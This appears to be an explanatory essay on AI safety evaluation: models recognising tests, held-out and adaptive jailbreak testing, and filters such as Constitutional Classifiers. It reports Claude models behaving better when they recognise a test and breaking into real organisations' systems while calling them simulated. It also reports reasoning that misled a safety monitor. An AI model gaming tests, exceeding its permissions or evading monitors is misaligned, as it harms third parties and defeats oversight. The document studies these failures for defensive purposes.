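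AISI then found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer that counted only those remarks would have thought evaluation awareness was falling. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly because evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests.

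Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers could try to make tests harder to recognise by removing descriptions of them from the training data. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes this for potentially dangerous models, though mostly on conceptual grounds so far. Removing the descriptions may help less as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that small models recognise tests by their format, whereas larger ones often work out by reasoning that they are being tested,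 which a model can do without having read about the test.

### What happens when the belief changes

Evaluation awareness spoils a test only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on a task with a tempting shortcut, run with and without a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from a single task. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

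Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined six models on long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction to a false one. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning because that seems to be what the testers want.

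Earlier experiments were just as mixed. Donnelly and colleagues describe one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Singh and Chaudhary flipped small models' behaviour about 71% of the time on average by removing test-like cues from prompts and altering the models' internals. They chose the 200 prompts because the models strongly recognised them as tests, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary tests.

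Developers have no standard way to correct a test score for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's own review found signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how these choices changed, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than its test results suggest.

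### When models took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as simulated.

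Anthropic at first accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement after altering the evidence and rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. The results differed between models.

| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What changed its conduct in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Signs of reality had no clear effect, but a flat statement that the target was real stopped the original plan every time |
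| An unreleased research model | They were a complete copy of the internet | It backed off in 5.5% of reruns after seeing a real company's name, and in all of them when researchers inserted the thought that the company was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that belonged to the exercise | Further signs of reality had no effect, but a notice forbidding access cut its activity against the target from about 69% to 23% of reruns |

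Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. When researchers reran one decision point with stronger signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them. So the model's stated belief can't fully explain its conduct, and Anthropic concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on with the task.

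How long a model had been acting on a plan also mattered. A reminder to attack only the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Researchers also gave the research model a clear way to report that its task had become impossible. In reruns from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four steps every time. In reruns from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.

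Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission, and it admitted this when researchers asked who had given permission. Correctly judging whether a situation is a test would not have prevented this mistake. Not all such cases involve a hidden internet connection, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident at AISI in which testers had deliberately put Mythos 5 online and it took unauthorised actions there.

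Anthropic then rebuilt a similar exercise as a genuine simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. A model that causes harm only in simulations it has correctly identified could get the same score as one that also mistakes real situations for simulations, but only the first would be safe to use. The newer models seem to behave better, but the replication can't show how they would treat a real company.

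Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has added one, which will help with similar cases but not with a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can test auditors as well as models through blind auditing exercises, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

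The teams succeeded, but they knew there was a flaw to find. Auditors of a new model don't know whether it has one, and they have to decide when to stop looking. An exercise that uses only flawed models also can't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a sound one. And the organisers can only plant flaws they have already thought of. The result shows that good access helps auditors find such flaws, but it gives much less reason to expect them to find one that arose by accident and looks like nothing they have seen.

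A method that misses a simple planted flaw is unlikely to find a subtle natural one, so failure in such an exercise is more informative than success. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They applied several tools for reading a model's internals, none of which used information about the symbol's meaning. None of the tools could reliably predict from the model's earlier activity whether the symbol would appear.

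The researchers consider this an easy case, since their model relied on conspicuous cues. It was also rather narrow, because the model added the symbol to nearly every question from a well-known exam but to only 5% of the requests in one standard test of harmful behaviour, a lower rate than the 15% for real conversations. The experiment therefore shows mostly that the tools could not detect when the model recognised exam questions. They might do better or worse at detecting when a model recognises a safety test.

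### Early flaws and internal inspection

The incidents also partly support the view that flaws show up early. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same faults in its models. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and an earlier Mythos model had searched for users' passwords to get a task done. The company could tell from these signs what kind of failure to expect, but not how serious it would become in exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours.

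While training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried a partial remedy: exercises that reward a model for admitting a task is impossible. It trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable and the alignment tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The weaker systems had provided a useful lesson, but the tests available at the time understated its importance.

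Internal inspection could help even if a model were trying to deceive its developers, because a model that controls what it writes may not control all the internal activity behind it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internals of six open models, with scores above 0.7. This shows only that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the model, not that the model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect such recognition and failed.

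Anthropic examined 234 steps at which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of them, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. The model may have had doubts it did not write down, but some of the tool's output is made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of AI labour will improve such tools. He also warns that a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't understand, however good the tools become.

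Developers currently rely heavily on what models write while they reason, and the incidents show how unreliable that can be. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to judge that no real harm was occurring. When the reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning would not work everywhere, though, since the same monitor caught the unreleased research model only because that model had recognized the harm it was causing and written about it.

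## Tests with attacks left out of the design

Anthropic added the missing exercise to its audits only after its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Researchers can look for such gaps earlier by keeping some known attacks out of a safeguard's design and training and using them only to test the finished safeguard. These are called held-out attacks.

### Leaving out attacks and leaving out families

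Testers first collect known attacks and sort them into families that work in similar ways. They give the builders some of the families and hold out the others. The builders train a filter or write rules from what they have, and then stop making changes. The testers then measure the attack success rate for both groups, with and without the safeguard. They need the rates without it because some families are stronger than others. Suppose the safeguard stops 90% of the attacks in the builders' families that would otherwise have succeeded. If it also stops 85% of such attacks in the held-out families, it probably responds to something the families have in common. If it stops only 20% of them, it mostly recognises the examples it was built from.

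The test is much easier to pass if it leaves out individual attacks instead of whole families. Suppose a collection holds 100 attacks from each of five families, and a filter blocks 98% of attacks from any family it has trained on and 40% from any other. If testers set aside 20 random attacks from each family, the filter still trains on 80 from every family and blocks 98 of the 100 held-out attacks. If they set aside one whole family instead, it blocks 40 of 100. Both tests use 400 attacks for training and 100 for testing, but the random one would give 98% even if the filter blocked no attacks from families it hadn't trained on.

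Testers can leave out each family in turn and use all 500 attacks, but they get only five results about new families. If the filter blocks 95%, 80%, 40%, 10% and 5% of the attacks in those families, the 46% average is a poor guide to how it will do against a sixth. The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' experiment were closer to the easy version of this test, because the defender had an example of every strategy.

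### Fog, snow and small changes to pixels

This kind of testing became established in image recognition. The standard defence was adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model while it is learning and train it on the altered pictures. They usually then tested the model with the same type of attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on pictures from 100 categories and tested them with eight attacks. Two were the usual attacks, which limit either the change to any single pixel or the overall size of the change. The other six included warping the picture, altering its compressed form, and adding fog or snow in whatever pattern fooled the model best.

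Their score for each attack is

100 × (the model's accuracy, summed over six strengths of the attack) ÷ (the best accuracy from training against that same attack, summed over the same strengths)

A model that scores 100 does as well as models trained specially for that attack.

| Training | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 14.0 |
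| **Changes of up to 4 steps per pixel** | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| **Changes of up to 16 steps per pixel** | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| **Changes of up to 32 steps per pixel** | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| **Changes of limited overall size, best setting** | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| **Both types of change, best setting** | 81.5 and 87.9 | 50.9 |

Every trained model in the table beat the undefended one, so some protection carried over. But moving from 4 steps per pixel to 16 raised the usual score by 17 points and lowered the average on unseen attacks by almost 5. A builder who looked only at the usual score would have picked the model that did worse on unseen attacks. Training against both types of change took twice as much computing as training against one and gained only 0.2 points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations and uses no attacks, raised another model's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without making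 it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Kang and colleagues say their six attacks do not cover everything an adversary might try. The paper's later version, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), has nineteen attacks outside the usual kind, eighteen of them new. It also replaces the earlier score with plain accuracy under unforeseen attacks.

### A bound on the damage from an unforeseen adversary

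Researchers had used "unforeseen" loosely, sometimes for any attack absent from training and sometimes only for attacks stronger than those in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) defined it exactly in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They describe a threat model as a rule that lists the altered versions an adversary may substitute for each input. The builder trains against a source list *S*, and the real adversary uses a target list *T*. The adversary is foreseen if *T* lies within *S*, and unforeseen if *T* contains everything in *S* and more.

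If the adversary is foreseen, a model that does well against the worst input in *S* must do at least as well against the worst in *T*. With an unforeseen adversary, the builder's own tests give only the least harm to expect. The gap depends on how the model represents its inputs. A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and classifies the picture from them. For each picture, take the two versions in *T* whose features are furthest apart. Variation, written *V*(*T*), is that largest distance averaged over all pictures. If *L*(*S*) and *L*(*T*) are the average losses when the adversary picks the worst version from each list, then

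*L*(*T*) − *L*(*S*) ≤ *ρ* × *σ* × *V*(*T*)

Here *σ* limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and *ρ* limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The unaltered picture is always on the list *S*, so the loss under *S* is at least the loss on that picture. The worst version in *T* is no further from that picture in features than the two most distant versions are from each other, so *σ* and *ρ* together limit how much greater its loss can be.

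A builder who does not know *T* can't measure variation across it, so Dai and colleagues asked when low variation across *S* guarantees low variation across *T*. They proved that it does for models that compute features by simple linear formulas, if *S* and *T* both limit the size of the change. Low variation across *S* guarantees nothing if *S* contains only the unaltered picture, because the variation is then zero however the model treats altered pictures. They had no proof for ordinary neural networks, but they measured 315 saved versions of their models and found that variation across *T* stayed below a fairly small multiple of variation across *S* for every pair of threat models they plotted.

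Their training method is ordinary adversarial training plus a penalty for variation across *S*. They tested it on small pictures in ten categories and counted a picture as safe only if the model classified it correctly under every attack, including the one used in training. For a model trained against per-pixel changes, the penalty raised the share of safe pictures from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.83% to 72.91%. For a model trained against changes of limited overall size, the share rose from 0.33% to 11.77%, and accuracy fell by only about three points. Adding the penalty to a different method, which trains on changes that barely alter how a picture looks, raised the share from 2.1% to 24.9% in one setting. The highest share in any setting was 28.8%.

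These are large relative gains, but the attacks still defeated every model on most pictures. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict real losses. The bound is even less useful for language models because, as Rando and colleagues pointed out, the attacker can usually send any text. If *T* contains every possible message, its variation is enormous, and the bound allows almost any loss.

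### Leaving out families of attacks on language models

Random splits can make filters for language models look much better than they are. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious messages from a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 messages from 18 public datasets. With random splits, a classifier had a 99.6% chance of rating a random malicious message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. That chance fell to 91.2% when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but by barely a percentage point on another.

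Part of the problem may be that eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless messages, so a classifier could label a message correctly just by recognising its source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that this explains the whole gap, because removing the features that most obviously depended on particular datasets hardly changed the score. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

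Two datasets can contain the same kind of attack, so leaving one dataset out of training may not leave out a whole family of attacks. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left out whole types of jailbreak. Their best filter missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when the data was split at random. When they left out one of three closely related types and kept the other two in training, it missed between 0% and 4% of the type left out. When they left out jailbreaks that made a moral appeal, the type least like the others, it missed 8% of them. The three related types could just as reasonably have been grouped into one family, and leaving out that family would have been a harder test. The researchers sorted most of the jailbreaks with a classifier that was a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of a left-out type may have remained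 in training.

Near-perfect results on held-out attack families are therefore hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training, with no false alarms. The attacks in all four families aimed to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions, and the detector may have learned to recognise that aim. In *BASIS* (2026), a detector trained on any one of six ways to plant instructions in a text could also tell the other five from harmless text. This suggests that such a detector could catch new attacks of the same sort, but it is little evidence that the detector could catch attacks that work on another principle.

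Sometimes a safeguard doesn't need training on attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.58% when also trained on two families of jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually contains a harmful request, so a model that recognises the request may be able to reject the jailbreak even if the disguise is new. Both versions also refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution.

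Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a detector that does poorly on held-out attacks may be just as weak on familiar ones. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports average scores of only 0.45 to 0.51 on held-out families, on a scale where 1 means that a detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. Only the difference between a detector's scores on familiar and held-out attacks can be attributed to novelty.

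### One model, two defences and nine held-out families

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It studies Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options. A company might use such a model to sort customer emails. An attacker who writes part of the text can try to make Laya pick the wrong option. Khan and P wrote 81 alterations and applied each to 566 texts. They limited themselves to four families of alteration when designing defences and held out nine.

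One defence was a filter that cleaned each text before Laya read it. The researchers designed it using only the four permitted attack families. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before they had any results on held-out attacks, so that readers could check that the code had not changed afterwards. They also wrote a second filter using their knowledge of all the families.

| Attacks | Success with no filter | With the filter based on four families | With the filter based on the whole list |
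|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserted sentences, permitted families** | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| **Inserted sentences, held-out families** | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| **Altered or invisible characters, held-out family** | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| **Padding with extra text, held-out families** | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The first filter stopped 72% of the otherwise successful attacks it was written to prevent, but only 27% of those that used new inserted sentences. Neither filter made Laya noticeably less accurate on unaltered texts, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference between them.

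The other defence was to retrain Laya on examples from the four permitted families. Compared with training on the same number of extra unaltered texts, this cut the success rate of new inserted sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%, but that of the held-out character changes and padding only from 25.4% to 20.2%. An average over all nine families would have hidden how poorly retraining carried over to other kinds of change.

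A test on one family of attacks can also mislead a builder choosing between safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several safeguards under two automated attack methods. One safeguard let through 3% of attempts by the first method and about 19% by the second, although the first method typically tried 720 candidate attacks per request and the second only 24. Another let through 75% by the first method and 7% by the second. A builder who tested only with the first method would have chosen the 3% safeguard without learning that the other was better against the second method.

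The rate of false alarms can also change on unfamiliar material. Khan and P set several detectors to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar harmless texts, and the rate rose to between 8% and 18% on harmless texts with new options or in other languages. Testers therefore have to hold out harmless messages as well as attacks.

### New to the safeguard, known to the tester

However carefully testers divide their attacks, a held-out test includes only attacks that someone has already imagined, and a safeguard's first encounter may be with one that nobody has. Khan and P concede that they held their attack families out from the defence, "not from us". Their table suggests how much a designer's knowledge can matter. The filter written with the whole list in mind let through far fewer character attacks than the other, though neither had been adjusted to any results. Even if a builder has only read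 the list of held-out families, the test may measure what the builder remembers more than how well the safeguard handles new attacks.

Such tests are still useful despite the objection, because people who can imagine an attack often misjudge what it will do. Khan and P wrote down 16 predictions, nearly all before they had any results, and six failed outright. They had expected retraining on one family of attacks to help little against others, but it helped a lot. They had also expected attacks on the descriptions of the options to be the most dangerous, but these hardly worked. A held-out test can correct such mistakes, though it can't measure how common unimagined families are or how much they differ from the rest.

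### Freezing the design and asking strangers

Testers can weaken the objection by freezing the safeguard before anyone writes the test attacks. Khan and P froze their filter after writing the attacks, so their knowledge of the attacks could still influence it. If the attacks are written after the freeze, the builder can't have prepared for them specifically. But a builder who also writes the attacks may overlook the same weaknesses they overlooked when designing the safeguard.

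Attack writers from outside a project are less likely to share its designers' blind spots. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests safeguards for AI systems that review legal contracts, where the other party might plant a misleading clause. A language model from a different family than the safeguard's wrote the held-out attacks without access to the project's own list. These attacks concerned four questions that the original attacks had not covered, such as limits on liability. The model also wrote a harmless counterpart to each attack, so that a safeguard could not score well by flagging every clause that gave an instruction. But the researchers still told the model what an attack should do, such as hide a finding or dictate a conclusion, so the attacks followed the project's idea of an attack even though their wording and subjects were new.

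The overlap between two independent lists of attack families gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose the builders list 20 families and strangers list 15. If 12 appear on both lists, the builders already knew 80% of the strangers' families, and the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. If only 3 appear on both, the estimate is 100. Both groups have probably read the same papers and forum posts, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

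### Testing in order of date

Testers can also train a safeguard on everything known by a certain date, freeze it, and test it on attacks discovered later. Nobody on the project then has to invent the attacks or decide where one family ends and another begins.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested jailbreak detectors on about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came mostly from public websites and forums. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained a detector every week on new messages, using its own verdicts as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages, as good a result as retraining with correct labels. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8% at the same false alarm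 rate.

The detector cannot keep up with all new attacks with so little help. When the researchers tested the weekly version on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that did not appear in their data, it caught only 9% of one and 12% of the other. People on the forums had mostly been building on one another's ideas in small steps, which the detector could follow. A date-ordered test measures only the novelty that appeared in the period it covers, and attacks in 2023 may have been less novel than usual.

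The dates are also less strict than they look. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts from 76 originals on one website, favoring popular or rising ones. They treated each original as new on the day its popularity peaked, so the test left out the earlier days when only a few people were using it. They built their detector on a language model that Meta released in 2024, after all these jailbreaks had become public, so its training data may have included some of them. A strict test would use a base model as old as the safeguard's training data.

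Public records also omit attacks that their finders kept secret. Piet and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about the detector and were not trying to evade it.

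## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the safeguard

An adaptive attacker studies a safeguard, notices what it blocks and changes method. Anyone with a serious purpose and some spare time is likely to do this, so a test on a fixed set of saved jailbreaks leaves out much of what the safeguard will face.

### The defender moves first

A developer must choose and deploy a safeguard before anyone attacks it, and the attacker then chooses an attack with the safeguard in view. Similarly, a rock, paper, scissors player who sees the opponent's hand before choosing wins every round, however much the opponent has practiced.

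Suppose a filter always stops 95 of 100 kinds of attack and never stops the other five. Testers who draw attacks at random from the 100 will measure an attack success rate of 5%. An attacker who tries one kind after another, dropping each one that fails, needs about 17 attempts on average and has a 97% chance of getting through within 50. An attacker who can guess from the filter's design which kinds it misses may need only one or two attempts.

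Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be the chance that attack *a* beats safeguard *d*. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures the average of *s*(*a*, *d*) over that list. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the largest *s*(*a*, *d*) against the safeguard the developer chose. A developer who trains the safeguard against the list can bring the average close to zero without lowering that largest value.

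In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had been reported as nearly unbreakable. They found that adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows its design. They wanted to measure the defence, not the attacker's limitations. Some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than exists, but a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented machines isn't secure in that sense, even if few people would bother.

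Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which fail against a determined attacker still stop some casual ones, and they think such filters are worth having as one part of a larger defence. A developer might also defend them by arguing that most real attackers are lazy and ill-informed. That is a good argument unless a single successful attack would do irrecoverable harm, in which case the developer has to worry about the most capable person who might try.

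### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but a failed attack proves only that this attacker did not find one with the method and time they had. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust. A test can at most fail to show that the defence is broken, and testers should try as hard as possible to break it before they report that result.

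A failed attack is better evidence that a safeguard works when the attackers are known to be skilled. If the same people have broken a dozen similar safeguards and can't break the next one, that one is probably better. Failure by people who have never broken a safeguard is weaker evidence, because they may lack the skill. Testers could check the attackers' skill by planting a weakness in a second safeguard, as in a blind auditing exercise, and seeing whether they find it.

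The choice of attacker can change the result considerably. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants alongside their automated attacks. On the scenarios where they compared the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time, even with limited information and feedback. Only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed for the group to count as successful, but a developer with a public product also faces that many people.

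Most large tests use a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Attackers can fool this judge as well as the safeguard, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand.

Even a good adaptive test becomes less useful if developers train against it. Nasr and colleagues ask defenders not to treat their attacks as a target. Once developers have tuned a safeguard until those attacks fail, the attacks no longer test how it handles new ones, and the next test needs an attacker who will try other methods.

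### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of adaptive tests on its Constitutional Classifiers. To train these filters, the developer starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and allow. A language model writes examples of both, and the developer trains the filter on them. To cover another danger, the developer can add a rule and generate more examples.

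In 2025, Sharma and colleagues described the first generation of a safeguard that used one filter to check the user's message and another to check the model's answer. Anthropic offered outside testers a reward for a universal jailbreak, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding one. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more permissive version online for about a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

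A robustness score means little without the refusal rate at which the developer obtained it, because any filter can resist attack by refusing nearly everything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built the second generation at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the practical version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing needed.

The researchers began by attacking the old filters again. Some attacks got through because each filter checked only part of a conversation, and the harm was visible only in the question and answer together. The researchers therefore built a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, alongside the user's message.

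This was more robust but needed 50% more computation. To reduce that, the researchers first put a smaller filter in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version they replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system combines the results of both.

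Paid testers attacked each version, trying to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

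| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing, old system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate filters for question and answer** | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| **One filter reading the whole exchange** | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| **Small filter, then a larger one** | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
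| **Probe, then a larger filter** | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. They found no method that got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic had made the safeguard far cheaper without any sign that it had become weaker. This is an achievement because cost and needless refusals are common reasons for leaving a safeguard out.

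The evidence that the final system is the strongest is weaker than the table suggests. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would yield one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the two-filter system's rate, they would yield one or none nearly half the time. The researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between some of the tests.

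Both of the main measures can be misleading. The discovery rate is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the number of attempts, and testers of the final system made roughly two attempts a minute. If testers send more small variations on the same idea, the number of attempts rises and the rate falls, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The other measure is the shortest time anyone took to find a vulnerability. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if each is equally hard, so a system with fewer known vulnerabilities tends to score better on both measures.

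The finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a subject, but in their results they look for one that answers all eight questions. The attack that took 30 hours worked on at least six, so it might well count under the looser definition. An attacker with one dangerous project may not need all eight answers.

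In 569,000 attempts, the paid testers found no jailbreak that got the two-filter system to answer every question. But according to a footnote, expert attackers working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anyone who saw only the reward programme's results would have thought the system had withstood attack. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but the hours and discoveries they report for the final version come from the reward programme.

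An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Such a drop would hinder someone who needs accurate help with a long project. But the large difference between the two attacks worries the researchers, because it suggests that people could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

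The refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests will have been harmful. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did, so biologists and chemists may be refused much more often than the average user.

### Minutes, hours and dollars

AISI measures a safeguard by the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the earlier one, using a weakness that was already public. For the later one, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. They had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

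Seven hours of work is a useful barrier to someone who is idly curious, but not much of one to an organisation that can hire experts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its staff did. However, only the first person has to do this work. If that person publishes the jailbreak, many others can use it in minutes until the developer repairs the filter.

The improvement is also narrow. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful subjects, because companies had concentrated their work on biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public contest, differences in general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. AISI thinks the effort developers put into safeguards matters more.

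Safeguards against cyberattacks have since received more of that effort. In 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and nobody outside OpenAI had a figure for the final one.

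FAR.AI reports the same kind of result in dollars. Claude Fable 5, like GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood attacks costing up to an estimated $14,000, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its least protected subject at $24. Even if each estimate is rough, differences that large show that developers can make ordinary attacks much more expensive when they try.

FAR.AI's own methods had not yet succeeded at a cost of $14,000. OpenAI had already searched GPT-5.6 for weaknesses, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, according to Forkast. This did not prevent the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described, so even a very large automated search can miss an attack that a person thinks of.

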